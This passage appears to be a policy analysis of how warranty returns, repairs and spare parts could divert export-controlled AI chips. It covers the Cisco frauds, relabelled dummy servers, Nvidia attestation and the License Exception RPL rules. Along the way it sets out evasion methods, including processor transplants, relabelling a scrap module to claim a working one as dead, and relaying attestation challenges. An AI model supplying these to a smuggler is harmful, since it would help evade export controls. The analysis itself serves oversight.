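These figures are averages over a steady flow. The number of outstanding units doesn't grow from year to year as long as they eventually come back, and most of the 148 would probably be in a storeroom or on a truck. But for 90 days, a stolen module looks the same as a late one. A manufacturer can treat each overdue unit as unusual and ask about it if returns are prompt, but when they are slow, more than a hundred modules are always outstanding, enough to fill 18 servers, and a few missing ones won't stand out.

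Units that never come back accumulate. If 2% of the 600 disappeared each year, 12 modules would be missing after one year and 36 after three, more than the 16 outstanding at any one time when returns are prompt.

Still, returns are a slow way to divert chips. The Taiwanese servers that allegedly reached China would hold 592 modules. To match that, the operator in this example would have to lose nearly every failed unit for a year, and many of those units would be broken. A smuggler who wants volume does better to buy through a front company. Returns offer a smaller, steadier supply of chips and parts, and a way to keep smuggled servers running.

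### Spares and parts that customers may keep

Some large operators keep spare parts on site to avoid waiting for deliveries. DGX customers can buy spares from authorised distributors and manage the stock themselves. A spare module on a shelf would be easy to lose track of because it isn't running, so monitoring software can't detect it. Unlike a returned unit, it is also known to work. If a technician fits it after a failure, the manufacturer may not learn of the change until the customer claims for the failed part, if at all.

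How far this applies to AI chips is uncertain. For the DGX-1, an early model, Nvidia (2018) offered only drives, fans, power supplies, memory and network cards as spares, not GPUs. If that is still its practice, spare GPUs are mostly held by its own service centres or by server makers, though operators can buy a few extra servers and take modules from them.

Media retention is a more deliberate exception. Customers pay for the right to keep a failed part when they get a replacement, because the part might still hold sensitive data. This is common and easy to justify for hard drives. There is less reason to do it for GPUs, because high-bandwidth memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but some organisations don't let any component that has handled secret data leave the building.

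Nvidia's *Media Retention Services* (2023) describes two versions of the service for the DGX A100 and H100. One covers only solid-state drives. The comprehensive version covers defective media "in all components within the covered system", which on an ordinary reading would include a GPU module with its memory. A datasheet from March 2026 still offers DGX customers the right to keep products during a return. Under Nvidia's earlier *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet* (2018), customers who upgraded a DGX-1 to a newer generation of GPU could pay to keep the entire tray of old GPUs.

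CompSource, an American reseller, lists comprehensive retention for an eight-GPU DGX H200 at about $103,000, slightly more than the price of three H100 modules in 2024. At that price, the service would be a poor way to collect broken chips, so most buyers probably have a real need for secrecy.

Dell is more restrictive about GPUs than about other parts. *Keep Your Hard Drive for Enterprise/Keep Your Components for Enterprise* (Dell, 2023), which describes its ordinary retention service, excludes GPUs and the baseboards that carry them. A separate service, described in *Keep Your GPU* (Dell, 2024), lets customers keep them. It appears to be for US federal customers, because the document is marked "Federal" and a Dell datasheet (2024) mentions the option only for those customers. They can use it for one repair per server during the contract, and for no more than 5% of their covered GPUs in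 total. Dell can cancel the service if a customer asks for replacements at well above the normal failure rate.

For 10,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers, the cap is 500 retained modules over the life of the contract. That is over three times the 148 that would be outstanding with 90-day returns, and the customer never has to return them. The customer must keep physical control of the modules and is responsible for destroying or disposing of them. Dell doesn't ask for proof, so its records would list both a shredded module and one that someone had taken as failed units the customer chose to keep.

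Federal agencies are an unlikely source of smuggled chips, so this service poses little risk. The same arrangement at a commercial data centre in Southeast Asia would be more worrying. Even a dead module has some value to an independent repairer as a source of parts.

### Frauds that exploited advance replacement

Criminals have been abusing advance replacement for years, mostly at the expense of Cisco, the US networking equipment maker. Two US cases show different weaknesses.

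In the more recent case, Vaughn Simon of Texas and two accomplices made 284 false warranty claims to Cisco between November 2014 and June 2017. They used invented identities and the serial numbers of real products that belonged to other people. They described faults that troubleshooting couldn't fix and promised to send back broken units they had never had. According to the IRS's *Texas man sentenced for defrauding Cisco Systems and other companies* (2022), 209 of the claims succeeded, and Cisco shipped hardware worth more than $1.7 million. Simon also targeted Sony, Canon, iRobot and others, and obtained goods worth more than $1.9 million in all. Most of the goods went to online buyers and equipment resellers.

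Simon got one year and three months in prison and had to pay back more than $1.9 million. An accomplice, Justin David May, got four years and eight months. Cisco's investigators uncovered the scheme and reported it to the FBI, but by then about three-quarters of the claims had succeeded. The prospect of a bill for the unreturned unit did not deter them, because the bill would have gone to a fictitious person.

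The earlier fraud did involve returns. Iheanyi Frank Chinasa of Maryland made counterfeit Cisco equipment. He or his partner, Robert Kendrick Chambliss, would report a fault in a product under warranty, receive a genuine replacement, and send Cisco a counterfeit as the failed unit. Checking only that every replacement had a matching return would not have caught this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison for Defrauding Cisco Systems* (2011) reports that a court ordered the two men to repay $18,761,825 between them. Chinasa received seven years in prison, and Chambliss, who pleaded guilty, received 12 months and a day.

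AI chips would be a more valuable target, but harder to obtain this way. Cisco lost an average of about $8,000 on each successful claim in the Simon case, roughly a quarter of what an H100 cost in 2024. To claim a replacement GPU, someone would normally need logs from a machine containing the original and, for a DGX, an entitlement in the name of a registered company. A depot would probably catch a crude counterfeit of a module from an eight-chip server if it tested the module.

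It is not publicly known whether anyone has run a comparable fraud with AI chips. The smuggling prosecutions described earlier concern false customers and false paperwork at the time of sale, and no warranty fraud appears in the accounts of them. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a manufacturer that writes off a few dozen modules has no obligation to announce it. Cisco's losses became public because it went to the FBI.

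The Cisco cases are an imperfect guide to what a smuggler would do. Simon had no broken hardware and Chinasa sent back fakes, so a manufacturer could have caught either by checking that the claimant had the product and that it was real. The owner of a smuggled H200 may have a real module with a real fault and a serial number that matches a legitimate sale, so the claim could pass those checks. The owner would instead be lying about who was using the chip and in which country, and warranty staff have little reason to ask about either.

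## Identifying a chip before and after repair

A module can come back from repair with its old serial number and a different processor. Under a warranty, it is still the same unit, because the serial number identifies what the customer bought. Export controls, however, restrict a module mainly because of what its processor can do. If a workshop moves a working H100 processor to another board, the serial number stays with the original board and no longer identifies the restricted item.

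It makes most sense to track custody by the processor package and treat the board as a spare part. Most records in the chain of sale track the board or the whole server instead.

### Layers of identity

The outermost identifier is the label on the shipping box, which lists what the factory packed. Inside the box, the server and each module have printed serial numbers, and the motherboard usually stores the server's number as well.

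Software can read two more identifiers from a running GPU. Nvidia's management tool, nvidia-smi, reports a serial number, which should match the printed one, and a UUID (universally unique identifier), which is not printed on any label. The serial number is stored in the board's configuration data, while the UUID appears to derive from a number built into the processor, so moving a processor to another board can pair its UUID with a different serial number.

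The innermost identifier is a private key, a secret number that Nvidia fixes inside the processor during manufacture. Software can't read the key and can only have the processor use it. Nvidia introduced this kind of identity check for GPUs with the H100, so it can't be used on the many A100s still in use.

The table shows what an inspector would find in the same server after four kinds of work.

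| Identifier | Module replaced | Baseboard replaced | New firmware | Processor moved to another board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box label | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Server serial number | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Module serial number, printed | New | Same | Same | Stays with the old board |
| Module serial number, read by software | New | Same | Same, unless someone rewrites it | Stays with the old board |
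| UUID | New | Same | Same | Moves with the processor |
| Key inside the processor | New | Same | Same | Moves with the processor |

Some stored serial numbers can be rewritten. When a technician replaces a server's motherboard, the server maker normally provides a way to write the old serial number to the new board. This is convenient for support, but it means that software may report whatever number someone last entered.

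Suppose a workshop has two broken H100 modules. Module A has a good board and a failed processor, and module B has a good processor and a burnt board. The workshop moves B's processor package to A's board and gets one working module, with A's serial number and B's key. If A was sold lawfully and B was smuggled, anyone who looks up the serial number will find A's lawful sale.

Only a record of which processor left the factory on which board would expose the mismatch. Nvidia is well placed to keep one, because it certifies the keys and sells the finished modules, but it isn't publicly known whether its depots can consult one. A mismatch wouldn't prove wrongdoing, because an authorised depot creates one whenever it fits a new package to an old board. An investigator would first have to check the depot's repair log.

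### Serial numbers on dummy servers

If inspectors only read labels, smugglers can deceive them without soldering anything. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people linked to Supermicro. They are Wally Liaw, the co-founder mentioned earlier; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who ran the Taiwan office (he is not the Nvidia manager charged in Taiwan); and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

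According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, the $2.5 billion in the case is the value of all the servers that a company in Southeast Asia bought from about 2024 onwards. The value that reached China may be lower. Servers worth more than $510 million allegedly went there after being sold between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

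Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, describes the alleged route. Supermicro assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to the Southeast Asian company, and a logistics firm then removed the identifying packaging and sent the servers to China in unmarked boxes.

As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it seem the buyer had enough data-centre space. In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. At eight modules each, they would have held nearly 17,000 AI chips. Prosecutors allege that the auditors were looking at non-working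 replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China.

The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection that December. A recording from 18 December allegedly shows Sun and others preparing for it by removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the dummies. EconoTimes reports that Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

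Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026). The plea supports the prosecutors' account but does not confirm every detail. A judge will sentence Sun on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027, while Chang remains at large. Supermicro is not a defendant. The company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

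Four days after prosecutors unsealed the indictment, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren asked the Commerce Department to review all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China or to intermediaries in Southeast Asia. In their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they wanted no licence renewed before "independent, in-person end-user verification". But the December inspection was already in person, and Commerce is independent of both Supermicro and its customer. If the allegations are true, the inspection failed because the inspectors relied on stickers. Switching on a single dummy server would have shown that it was fake. This is inconvenient in a warehouse, because an AI server needs far more power than an ordinary socket supplies, but inspectors could pick a server at random and have it taken to a data centre.

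### A serial number in a loan filing

A serial number can be used to trace a rack to its manufacturer, as in the Gigabyte case of November 2026. Shanghai Shuoyao, a Chinese company, had pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), and the loan documents included its serial number. Bloomberg's reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*. The documents listed the rack's location as a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, founder of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was once Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

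Gigabyte at first declined to identify the original buyer. On 30 November, three days after Bloomberg's report, it said it had traced the serial numbers to a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It didn't name the customer and said it didn't know how the equipment had got to Shanghai, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte believed it had since sent the customer further small shipments, and promised to stop if it found a breach of their agreement. It declined to say whether Megaspeed, which the United States had blacklisted the week before, was a customer. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

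The paperwork for the original sale seems to have been in order. Gigabyte described the rack as a sample machine and said it had obtained US export permission before shipping it, according to DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026). The customer had also given a written assurance against diversion, which Gigabyte requires of all its customers.

The serial number therefore linked a bank filing in Shanghai to a particular sale in Malaysia within days. It couldn't prove that the rack was in Shanghai, because Bloomberg found the number in documents and didn't inspect the hardware. A borrower might pledge equipment it doesn't have, or copy a number from someone else's machine. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) reports, more cautiously than other accounts, that Gigabyte was still investigating whether the rack in Shanghai was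 the one it had shipped. It probably was, since an invented number would be unlikely to match a real GB300 rack.

Even a confirmed match would identify only the rack. If 1% to 9% of modules must be removed each year because of faults, as estimated earlier, technicians could have replaced one to six of its 72 GPUs in the year since the sale without changing the rack's serial number.

TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) notes that serial numbers often help only after the fact, in this case about a year after the sale. An investigator who has a serial number can still use it to trace the buyer and question them. But a serial number on a sticker is almost worthless to an inspector trying to confirm that a machine is the one in the sales record. The dummy servers allegedly carried genuine serial numbers, so looking them up would have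 confirmed a genuine sale.

### How a working chip proves its identity

Device attestation is a cryptographic exchange in which a working chip proves its identity with the key stored inside it. Nvidia built it for confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. Before sending secrets to a rented GPU, the customer wants proof that it is a real Nvidia product with unmodified firmware. An inspector could use the same exchange, which Nvidia's technical documents for the H100 set out roughly as follows:

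1. During manufacture, Nvidia gives each processor a unique pair of keys. The private key stays inside the processor, and Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The verifier, who may be a customer or an inspector, sends the processor a challenge containing a long random number that nobody has used before.
3. The processor puts this number in a report together with measurements, which are short digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings, and signs the report.
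4. The verifier follows the certificate chain. Another certificate vouches for the processor's own, and so on up to a root certificate that belongs to Nvidia. The verifier also checks that Nvidia hasn't revoked any of them.
5. The verifier uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the report contains the random number from the challenge.
6. Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with the values Nvidia publishes for genuine firmware.

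In symbols, if *k* is the private key, *K* the public key, *m* the measurements and *n* the random number, the processor computes

s = Sign(k, m + n)

where m + n means the two joined together, and the verifier tests whether Verify(K, m + n, s) holds. Anyone can run this test, but only the holder of *k* can produce an *s* that passes. Because *n* is new each time, a recording of an old answer is useless. A hair dryer doesn't help either, since nobody can peel off the key and stick it to a replica.

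New firmware changes the measurements but not the processor's identity. The processor still signs with its original key after a transplant, so attestation tracks the part that matters for export controls. But the verifier needs Nvidia's records to learn which serial number the processor was sold under.

A successful attestation shows that a particular processor is working and has received the verifier's challenge, but not who owns the processor or where it is. A replica in a Malaysian warehouse could contain a cheap computer that forwards the challenge over the internet to the real chip in Shenzhen and passes back the signed answer. Every step above would succeed. An inspector on site can make this much harder by disconnecting the server from all networks and sending the challenge from their own laptop.

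From a distance, the verifier can time the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ 200 km × (total time − signing time) / 2, with both times in milliseconds

Suppose a verifier in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer in 20 milliseconds. Even if signing took no time, the chip must be within 2,000 km, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km away. Forwarding the challenge can only add delay, so it can't make a distant chip seem close.

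Signing takes time, and the verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time the chip could need. In an illustrative case where the answer took 120 milliseconds and signing takes at least 80, the chip could be up to 4,000 km away, which no longer rules out Shenzhen. Timing therefore works best when the verifier is near the declared site and the chip signs at a predictable speed.

All of this depends on the owner's cooperation. A smuggler can keep a chip off the internet, and the verifier then learns only that it isn't responding. A chip that has broken down or is being shipped to a depot doesn't respond either.

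### Chips that cannot answer

Attestation requires a chip to sign a challenge, which a dead chip cannot do. This is the main obstacle to using attestation for warranty returns, since most returned chips have stopped running properly, but it affects fewer units than it might seem to.

Many modules that fail in a data centre still have a processor that can sign. One with worn-out memory or a faulty NVLink connection may be useless for training AI models but still able to answer a challenge. One that has dropped off the server's internal bus may respond again once the depot puts it in a test machine. If a power regulator has burnt out, the processor may work again once a technician replaces the regulator. A depot could therefore challenge every returned module on arrival and again after any repair. Only modules with a destroyed processor, or with damage too costly to fix, would fail to respond.

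For those, the depot has to fall back on weaker evidence.

| Method | What it identifies | How a cheat could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the printed label | The sale, if the label belongs to the module | Move or copy the label |
| Reading the board's stored serial number | The board | Rewrite the data, or swap the memory chip that holds it |
| Inspecting the package's markings and solder | The package, if the factory recorded its markings | Copy the markings onto another package |
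| Checking the last attestation before the failure | The processor that was working at the time | Send back a different module |

A technician can often read the board's stored serial number with a separate instrument even if the processor is dead. The stored number is better evidence than a sticker because changing it takes equipment and skill. But both identify the board, so even if they match, the depot doesn't know whether the processor is the original one.

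Physical inspection can help show whether a module still has its original chip. Chip makers normally mark each package with at least a production batch code, which would reveal a replacement from the wrong year but not one from the same batch. Under a microscope or an X-ray machine, a technician may also see that someone has melted and remade the solder joints. This takes skilled labour, but an hour of it costs little compared with an H100. The inspector needs to know the module's repair history, because an authorised repair leaves similar traces.

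The last attestation before failure is the only one of these methods that ties a claim to a particular key. If an operator's GPUs answer a challenge every day, the manufacturer knows which processor stopped answering and when, to within a day. It can reject a claim for a module that was never in the customer's fleet, which would stop a fraud like Simon's against Cisco. If a processor that the customer reported dead later signs a challenge somewhere else, the manufacturer knows that either the claim was false or the chip went missing afterwards. But attestation doesn't cover the return itself. With advance replacement, the failed module may spend two or three weeks in a storeroom and in transit, and the earlier record can't show that the module sent back is the same one.

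Unlike the broken module, the replacement works, so the manufacturer can ask the customer to have it answer a challenge as soon as it is installed, and can time the answer. This checks the more valuable of the two modules, since a smuggler would rather have one that works.

The hardest case to catch is a customer who reports a working module as dead. The customer buys a broken H100 for scrap, gives it the working module's label and stored serial number, and sends it in. The depot finds a genuine, broken H100 whose serial number matches the claim. The working module's last attestation also fits the claim, because the customer just switched that module off. Chinasa sent counterfeits to Cisco, which a competent test could expose, but here the returned hardware is real. The customer ends up with two working modules, the original and the replacement, while the manufacturer believes it has received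 and scrapped the original.

The depot's best chance of detecting the fraud is to revive the processor in the box, which would then sign with the wrong key. A careful cheat would therefore choose a module whose processor is beyond repair, leaving the depot with only the markings on the package to identify it.

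## What US export rules allow for repair and replacement

Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, sending a repaired or replacement module back to a customer is an export if the module leaves the United States and a reexport if it goes from one foreign country to another. This is true even if the customer already owns the module or pays nothing for the replacement. If a new chip would need a licence to reach that customer, a repaired one normally does too, unless an exception applies.

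The main exception for repairs is License Exception RPL. The conditions described here come from the government's online text, eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, as it stood on 13 August 2026. They had last changed in April 2024. A later rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and amends the parts of the regulations that contain RPL and the record-keeping rules, but BIS's summary mentions no change to RPL itself.

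### When a repair needs an exception

Many returns don't need RPL, because the customer could receive a new chip without a licence. For example, a Taiwanese company with no Chinese parent could receive a replacement this way.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule restored the licence requirement for AI chips going to three groups of countries, which BIS labels D:1, D:4 and D:5. China, including Hong Kong, is in D:5, the group under a US arms embargo. The rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. In those five countries, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence wherever it operates.

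BIS has barred the use of most license exceptions for AI chips going to the most sensitive destinations. Section 740.2(a)(9)(ii) of eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* lists the few that were still available in July 2026. The list applies to chips classified as 3A090 and computers classified as 4A090, the two export control classification numbers (ECCNs) that cover most restricted AI hardware. RPL is on the list, both for shipments to China and for shipments to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, but each shipment must still meet RPL's own conditions.

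### Replacing a part or a whole unit

RPL has separate conditions for replacing a part of a machine and replacing a whole unit. The table compares them for a destination such as China or Malaysia.

| Condition | Replacement part, paragraph (a) | Replacement unit, paragraph (b)(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for replacement | Immediate repair, including of worn parts | A defective or unusable unit, but not one worn out by normal use |
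| Original export | Lawful, with no breach of its conditions | Made under a licence or other authorisation |
| Price | No condition | Free, except for transport and labour |
| Performance | No improvement | No improvement |
| Old item | Destroyed abroad or returned promptly | Destroyed abroad or returned, before the replacement is exported or promptly afterwards |
| Spares for future use | Banned, except to top up an authorised stock | Banned |

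The requirement of a lawful original export matters most for smuggled chips. Only the original exporter, or someone who has confirmed that the original export was authorised, may send a replacement part. Exports that needed no licence at the time also count as authorised, according to BIS's *How to use License Exception RPL*, a guide for exporters of chemical equipment. Its example is a set of pumps and spare parts sent to South America in 2004.

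On a plain reading, a technician who swaps one AI module in a server is replacing a part rather than a whole unit, though the classification isn't obvious. The definition of a part includes subassemblies, and one of its examples is a printed circuit board with components mounted on it, which describes a GPU module well. The definition excludes "major subsystems" made up of several subassemblies, which might rule out a baseboard with all eight modules attached. A complete server would have to qualify as a whole unit.

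A GPU that has used up its spare memory rows after three years of heavy work is arguably worn out from normal use. Paragraph (a) allows its replacement and lets the supplier charge for it, but paragraph (b)(3) may not allow the replacement.

The ban on improvements is hard to apply to chips. BIS's guide measures improvement by the criteria in the item's export classification. For example, a pump part that raises the flow from 20 to 22 cubic metres an hour can be acceptable, but one that raises it to 60 is not. For AI chips, the main criterion is processing power. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so by this test a depot that had run out of H100s could send an H200 instead. But the regulation also refers to "capability" and "productivity", and the H200's larger, faster memory improves both for many AI tasks, so a careful exporter would ask BIS before sending one.

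### Returning the same unit after repair

Paragraph (b)(2) covers a unit that goes to a repairer and comes back. Servicing means inspection, testing, calibration or repair, and the unit may return with new parts. For most countries in group D:1, which includes China, the original licence holder must make the return shipment, and the end user and end use must be unchanged.

The text applies these two conditions to D:1 countries "except the People's Republic of China". This could mean that China is exempt from the conditions, so a repaired unit can return there under the general permission. It could also mean that this conditional permission is the only one for D:1 countries, and that China doesn't have it.

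The first reading fits the rest of the section better. The conditions for whole-unit replacements use almost the same words when they set a deadline of 12 months or the warranty period, whichever is shorter, and there the phrase clearly exempts exporters to China from the deadline. But it would be odd in 2026 for a rule to treat China more generously than its neighbours, and a company's lawyers might well prefer not to rely on the first reading.

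### How RPL fits with warranty terms

Advance replacement can meet RPL's conditions, because RPL allows the old unit to be returned after the new one ships. The old unit must be returned "promptly", but RPL gives no number of days. The 10 to 30 days that suppliers usually allow would probably be acceptable, while 90 days would be harder to defend.

The DGX terms conflict more clearly with RPL. Billing a customer who never returns the failed module doesn't satisfy the exception, which requires someone to destroy or return the old module. If a customer in Malaysia keeps both the failed module and its replacement, the supplier has not met a condition of the exception it relied on. BIS's *General Prohibitions* makes that failure itself a violation, under General Prohibition Nine. Services that let customers keep failed parts for security reasons have the same problem until someone destroys the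 parts.

However, the evidence of destruction can be weak. BIS tells exporters in its guide to get a statement from the end user describing how the old item "will be disposed of", and sending it for scrap metal or recycling is enough. This may be reasonable for a corroded pump, but a scrap dealer can sell a broken H100 module to a workshop for parts.

The ban on spares also affects fast repair services, because a supplier can't use RPL to stock a Malaysian warehouse with modules in case customers need them. It can only use RPL to replace spares that BIS authorised along with the original equipment, one for each spare used. If the licence covered 50 spare modules and technicians fitted three, the supplier may send three more. A warehouse owned by an American company might instead qualify for the exemption in the November rule. But handing a module from that warehouse to a Malaysian customer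 is an in-country transfer, which now needs permission too. According to BIS's *License Exceptions*, an exception that allows reexports also covers such transfers on the same conditions, so RPL could apply to the handover.

### What records the exporter must keep

RPL has its own record-keeping rule, in paragraph (c), which covers almost everything an investigator would want. Exporters must record a description of the item, the type of repair, its location, the recipient's name and address, the quantity and the destination country. They must also keep a certification that the old item was destroyed or returned, and BIS can request these records at any time.

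Paragraph (c) doesn't apply to AI chips. It covers equipment and software for detecting explosives and concealed objects, and the "600 series" of military items, but doesn't name 3A090 or 4A090. Section 8, on auditing, includes proposals to change that.

Under the general rules, anyone who uses an exception certifies that its conditions are met. Part 762 of the regulations also requires them to keep records of the transaction, such as contracts, invoices and correspondence, normally for five years. If the shipment needs an electronic export filing, the exporter also enters the code RPL, the item's classification and a description. BIS could use these filings to search for AI chips shipped under RPL. But an exporter could comply with all of these rules without recording the serial number of the failed module or which module replaced it.

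### Servicing a chip known to be smuggled

Under General Prohibition Ten, nobody may sell, buy, store, use, transport "or otherwise service" an item subject to the regulations if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it, even if someone else committed the violation. No licence exception overrides this. BIS repeats the ban in its enforcement rules, which also forbid negotiations to facilitate such dealings.

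A repairer would gain little by arguing that "otherwise service" refers to logistics because it follows "transport" and "forward". A workshop that takes in a smuggled H100 also stores it, and probably runs it to test the repair.

The ban depends on knowledge, which the regulations define broadly. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if someone deliberately avoids the facts. A depot that receives a module with a clean sales record and a plausible claim probably doesn't have such knowledge. If the depot then learns from the logs that the server was running in Shenzhen, it does have that knowledge and can't lawfully continue the repair as usual.

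BIS also applies the ban to foreigners. Its *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported*, which deals with Libya, restates the ban as covering any person, "including a non-U.S. Third Party". On that view, a Shenzhen workshop breaks US law when it knowingly repairs a smuggled chip. The law is hard to enforce there because US agents can't inspect the workshop without China's consent.

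BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirms that Chinese-owned companies outside China have needed licences for AI chips since November 2023. Until further notice, the guidance does not require "bona fide operators of data centers" who otherwise comply to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing such chips.

Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* interprets this concession as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that BIS doesn't define a bona fide operator. An operator who knowingly bought smuggled chips would struggle to qualify. The concession mentions operators but not manufacturers or independent repairers, and it doesn't authorise anyone to export a replacement.

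### Five cases

The results in this table are interpretations of the published rules, not rulings by BIS or a court. They assume the customer isn't on a US blacklist and has no prohibited military use for the chip.

| Case | Can the supplier use RPL? | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A100 sold in China before September 2022 | Probably | A cautious reading of the China wording, if the same unit has to return after repair |
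| Smuggled H100 in China | No | The unlawful original export |
| H200 licensed for China | Probably | A licence condition on replacements |
| Malaysian module repaired in Taiwan | Yes, for the journey back | An unlawful original export or a change of user |
| Chinese-owned data centre in Singapore | Sometimes | A missing original licence, or the new end-use rule |

**The A100 in China.** Nvidia needed no licence for this sale. Under BIS's guide, such an export counts as authorised, and section 740.2 does not bar the use of licence exception RPL. Nvidia could therefore send an equivalent A100 module if the old one is destroyed or returned. The standard three-year warranty has expired, so the customer would probably have to pay. Payment would rule out a whole-unit replacement, which must be free, but not a replacement part.

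RPL wouldn't help a customer that BIS has since added to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations. Licence exceptions generally don't override restrictions on particular users and uses.

A smuggled H100 does not meet the first condition of License Exception RPL, whether the supplier treats the module as a part or as a whole unit. General Prohibition Ten separately bars anyone who knows the chip's history from repairing it. A workshop in China could hardly have claimed not to know that history in 2025, because the United States had restricted the H100 before its launch.

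The result is less clear if the owner makes the claim through a front company in Taiwan. A replacement sent to a Taiwanese address ordinarily needs no licence, so the supplier doesn't have to consider RPL or its conditions. Taking the replacement on to China would be a new violation, but the supplier wouldn't have knowingly serviced a smuggled chip. RPL therefore doesn't prevent the kind of false claim a smuggler would be most likely to make.

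An H200 that reached China under a 2026 licence was lawfully exported, so RPL is available unless the licence requires a separate licence for replacements. BIS doesn't normally publish individual licences, so outsiders can't check for such a condition.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) created the route for exporting H200s to China. Exporters must certify, among other things, that the recipient has adequate security procedures and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. License Exception RPL contains neither requirement. Without a special condition, a replacement could apparently go to China with fewer checks than the chip it replaces, so it would be sensible to include one.

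Sending a module from Malaysia to Taiwan for repair ordinarily requires no licence. Sending it back has required one since 19 November 2026, unless the owner qualifies for the exemption for American companies. However, licence exception RPL expressly covers items sent to "a foreign party for servicing", so the depot can return the repaired module without a licence.

In an opinion for BIS, Hess (2004) told a company that RPL covers returning a repaired item to its foreign owner, but not sending an item from the United States to Germany for repair and then bringing it back.

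If the Taiwanese depot sends a different module, it must also ensure that the failed module reached its present location in accordance with US law and "continue[s] to be legally used". This is the closest RPL comes to a custody check. Before November, the depot didn't have to make this check for an ordinary Malaysian customer, because no licence requirement was in force. Now it does, but the RMA forms described earlier have no field for the server's location.

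For the Chinese-owned data centre in Singapore, the supplier can in principle use licence exception RPL if the chips arrived before the licence requirement of November 2023, or arrived later with a licence. It can't use RPL for chips that arrived later without a licence, because the original export was unlawful. The May guidance may still allow the operator to repair its own servers or move working modules between them.

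The November rule adds another obstacle. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

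The threshold is equivalent to only 95 eight-GPU servers. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue the service. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt. Because the rule restricts end use, licence exception RPL wouldn't normally override it, and even a single replacement module could need a licence.

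### The RTX 4090 refunds

Returns of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card show how companies behave when they are unsure whether they can send a repaired product back to the customer. The card, Nvidia's most powerful for gaming at the time, was fast enough that the October 2023 rules restricted its sale to China. Customers in Hong Kong already owned many of them, some still under warranty.

In 2024 the Hong Kong outlet HKEPC asked Nvidia's regional representatives what would happen to these cards. Zuhair's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 RMA in China Becomes a Huge Issue* reports that simple repairs, such as fan replacements, were done in Hong Kong, while Taiwanese brands sent cards with more serious faults to Taiwan. A card sent to Taiwan could not be sent back if the warranty claim proved invalid, so the manufacturer refunded the customer in full.

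If the China wording is read leniently, RPL would have allowed the return of a card that had been lawfully sold and then repaired. A card whose claim was rejected might also have qualified, because "servicing" includes inspection and testing, but that case is less clear. The manufacturers may have read the rule more strictly, or decided that checking each card's history would cost more than a refund. Zuhair notes that customers could exploit the policy, though no such case had come to light.

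A refund is better for custody than a replacement because the restricted card stays in Taiwan, the customer receives only money, and nobody has to prove that an old unit was destroyed. But a refund would be much less useful to an AI company that needs its servers running than to a gamer, especially if the company couldn't lawfully buy another chip.

### Whether Nvidia can repair restricted chips in China

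Reuters reported in July 2025, in an article carried by BNN Bloomberg, that Nvidia "cannot legally provide repair or replacement items for restricted products in China". This is right for smuggled chips, the article's main subject, but seems too broad for restricted products in general. RPL appears to allow replacements for A100s that arrived before the restriction, and may allow them for licensed H200s.

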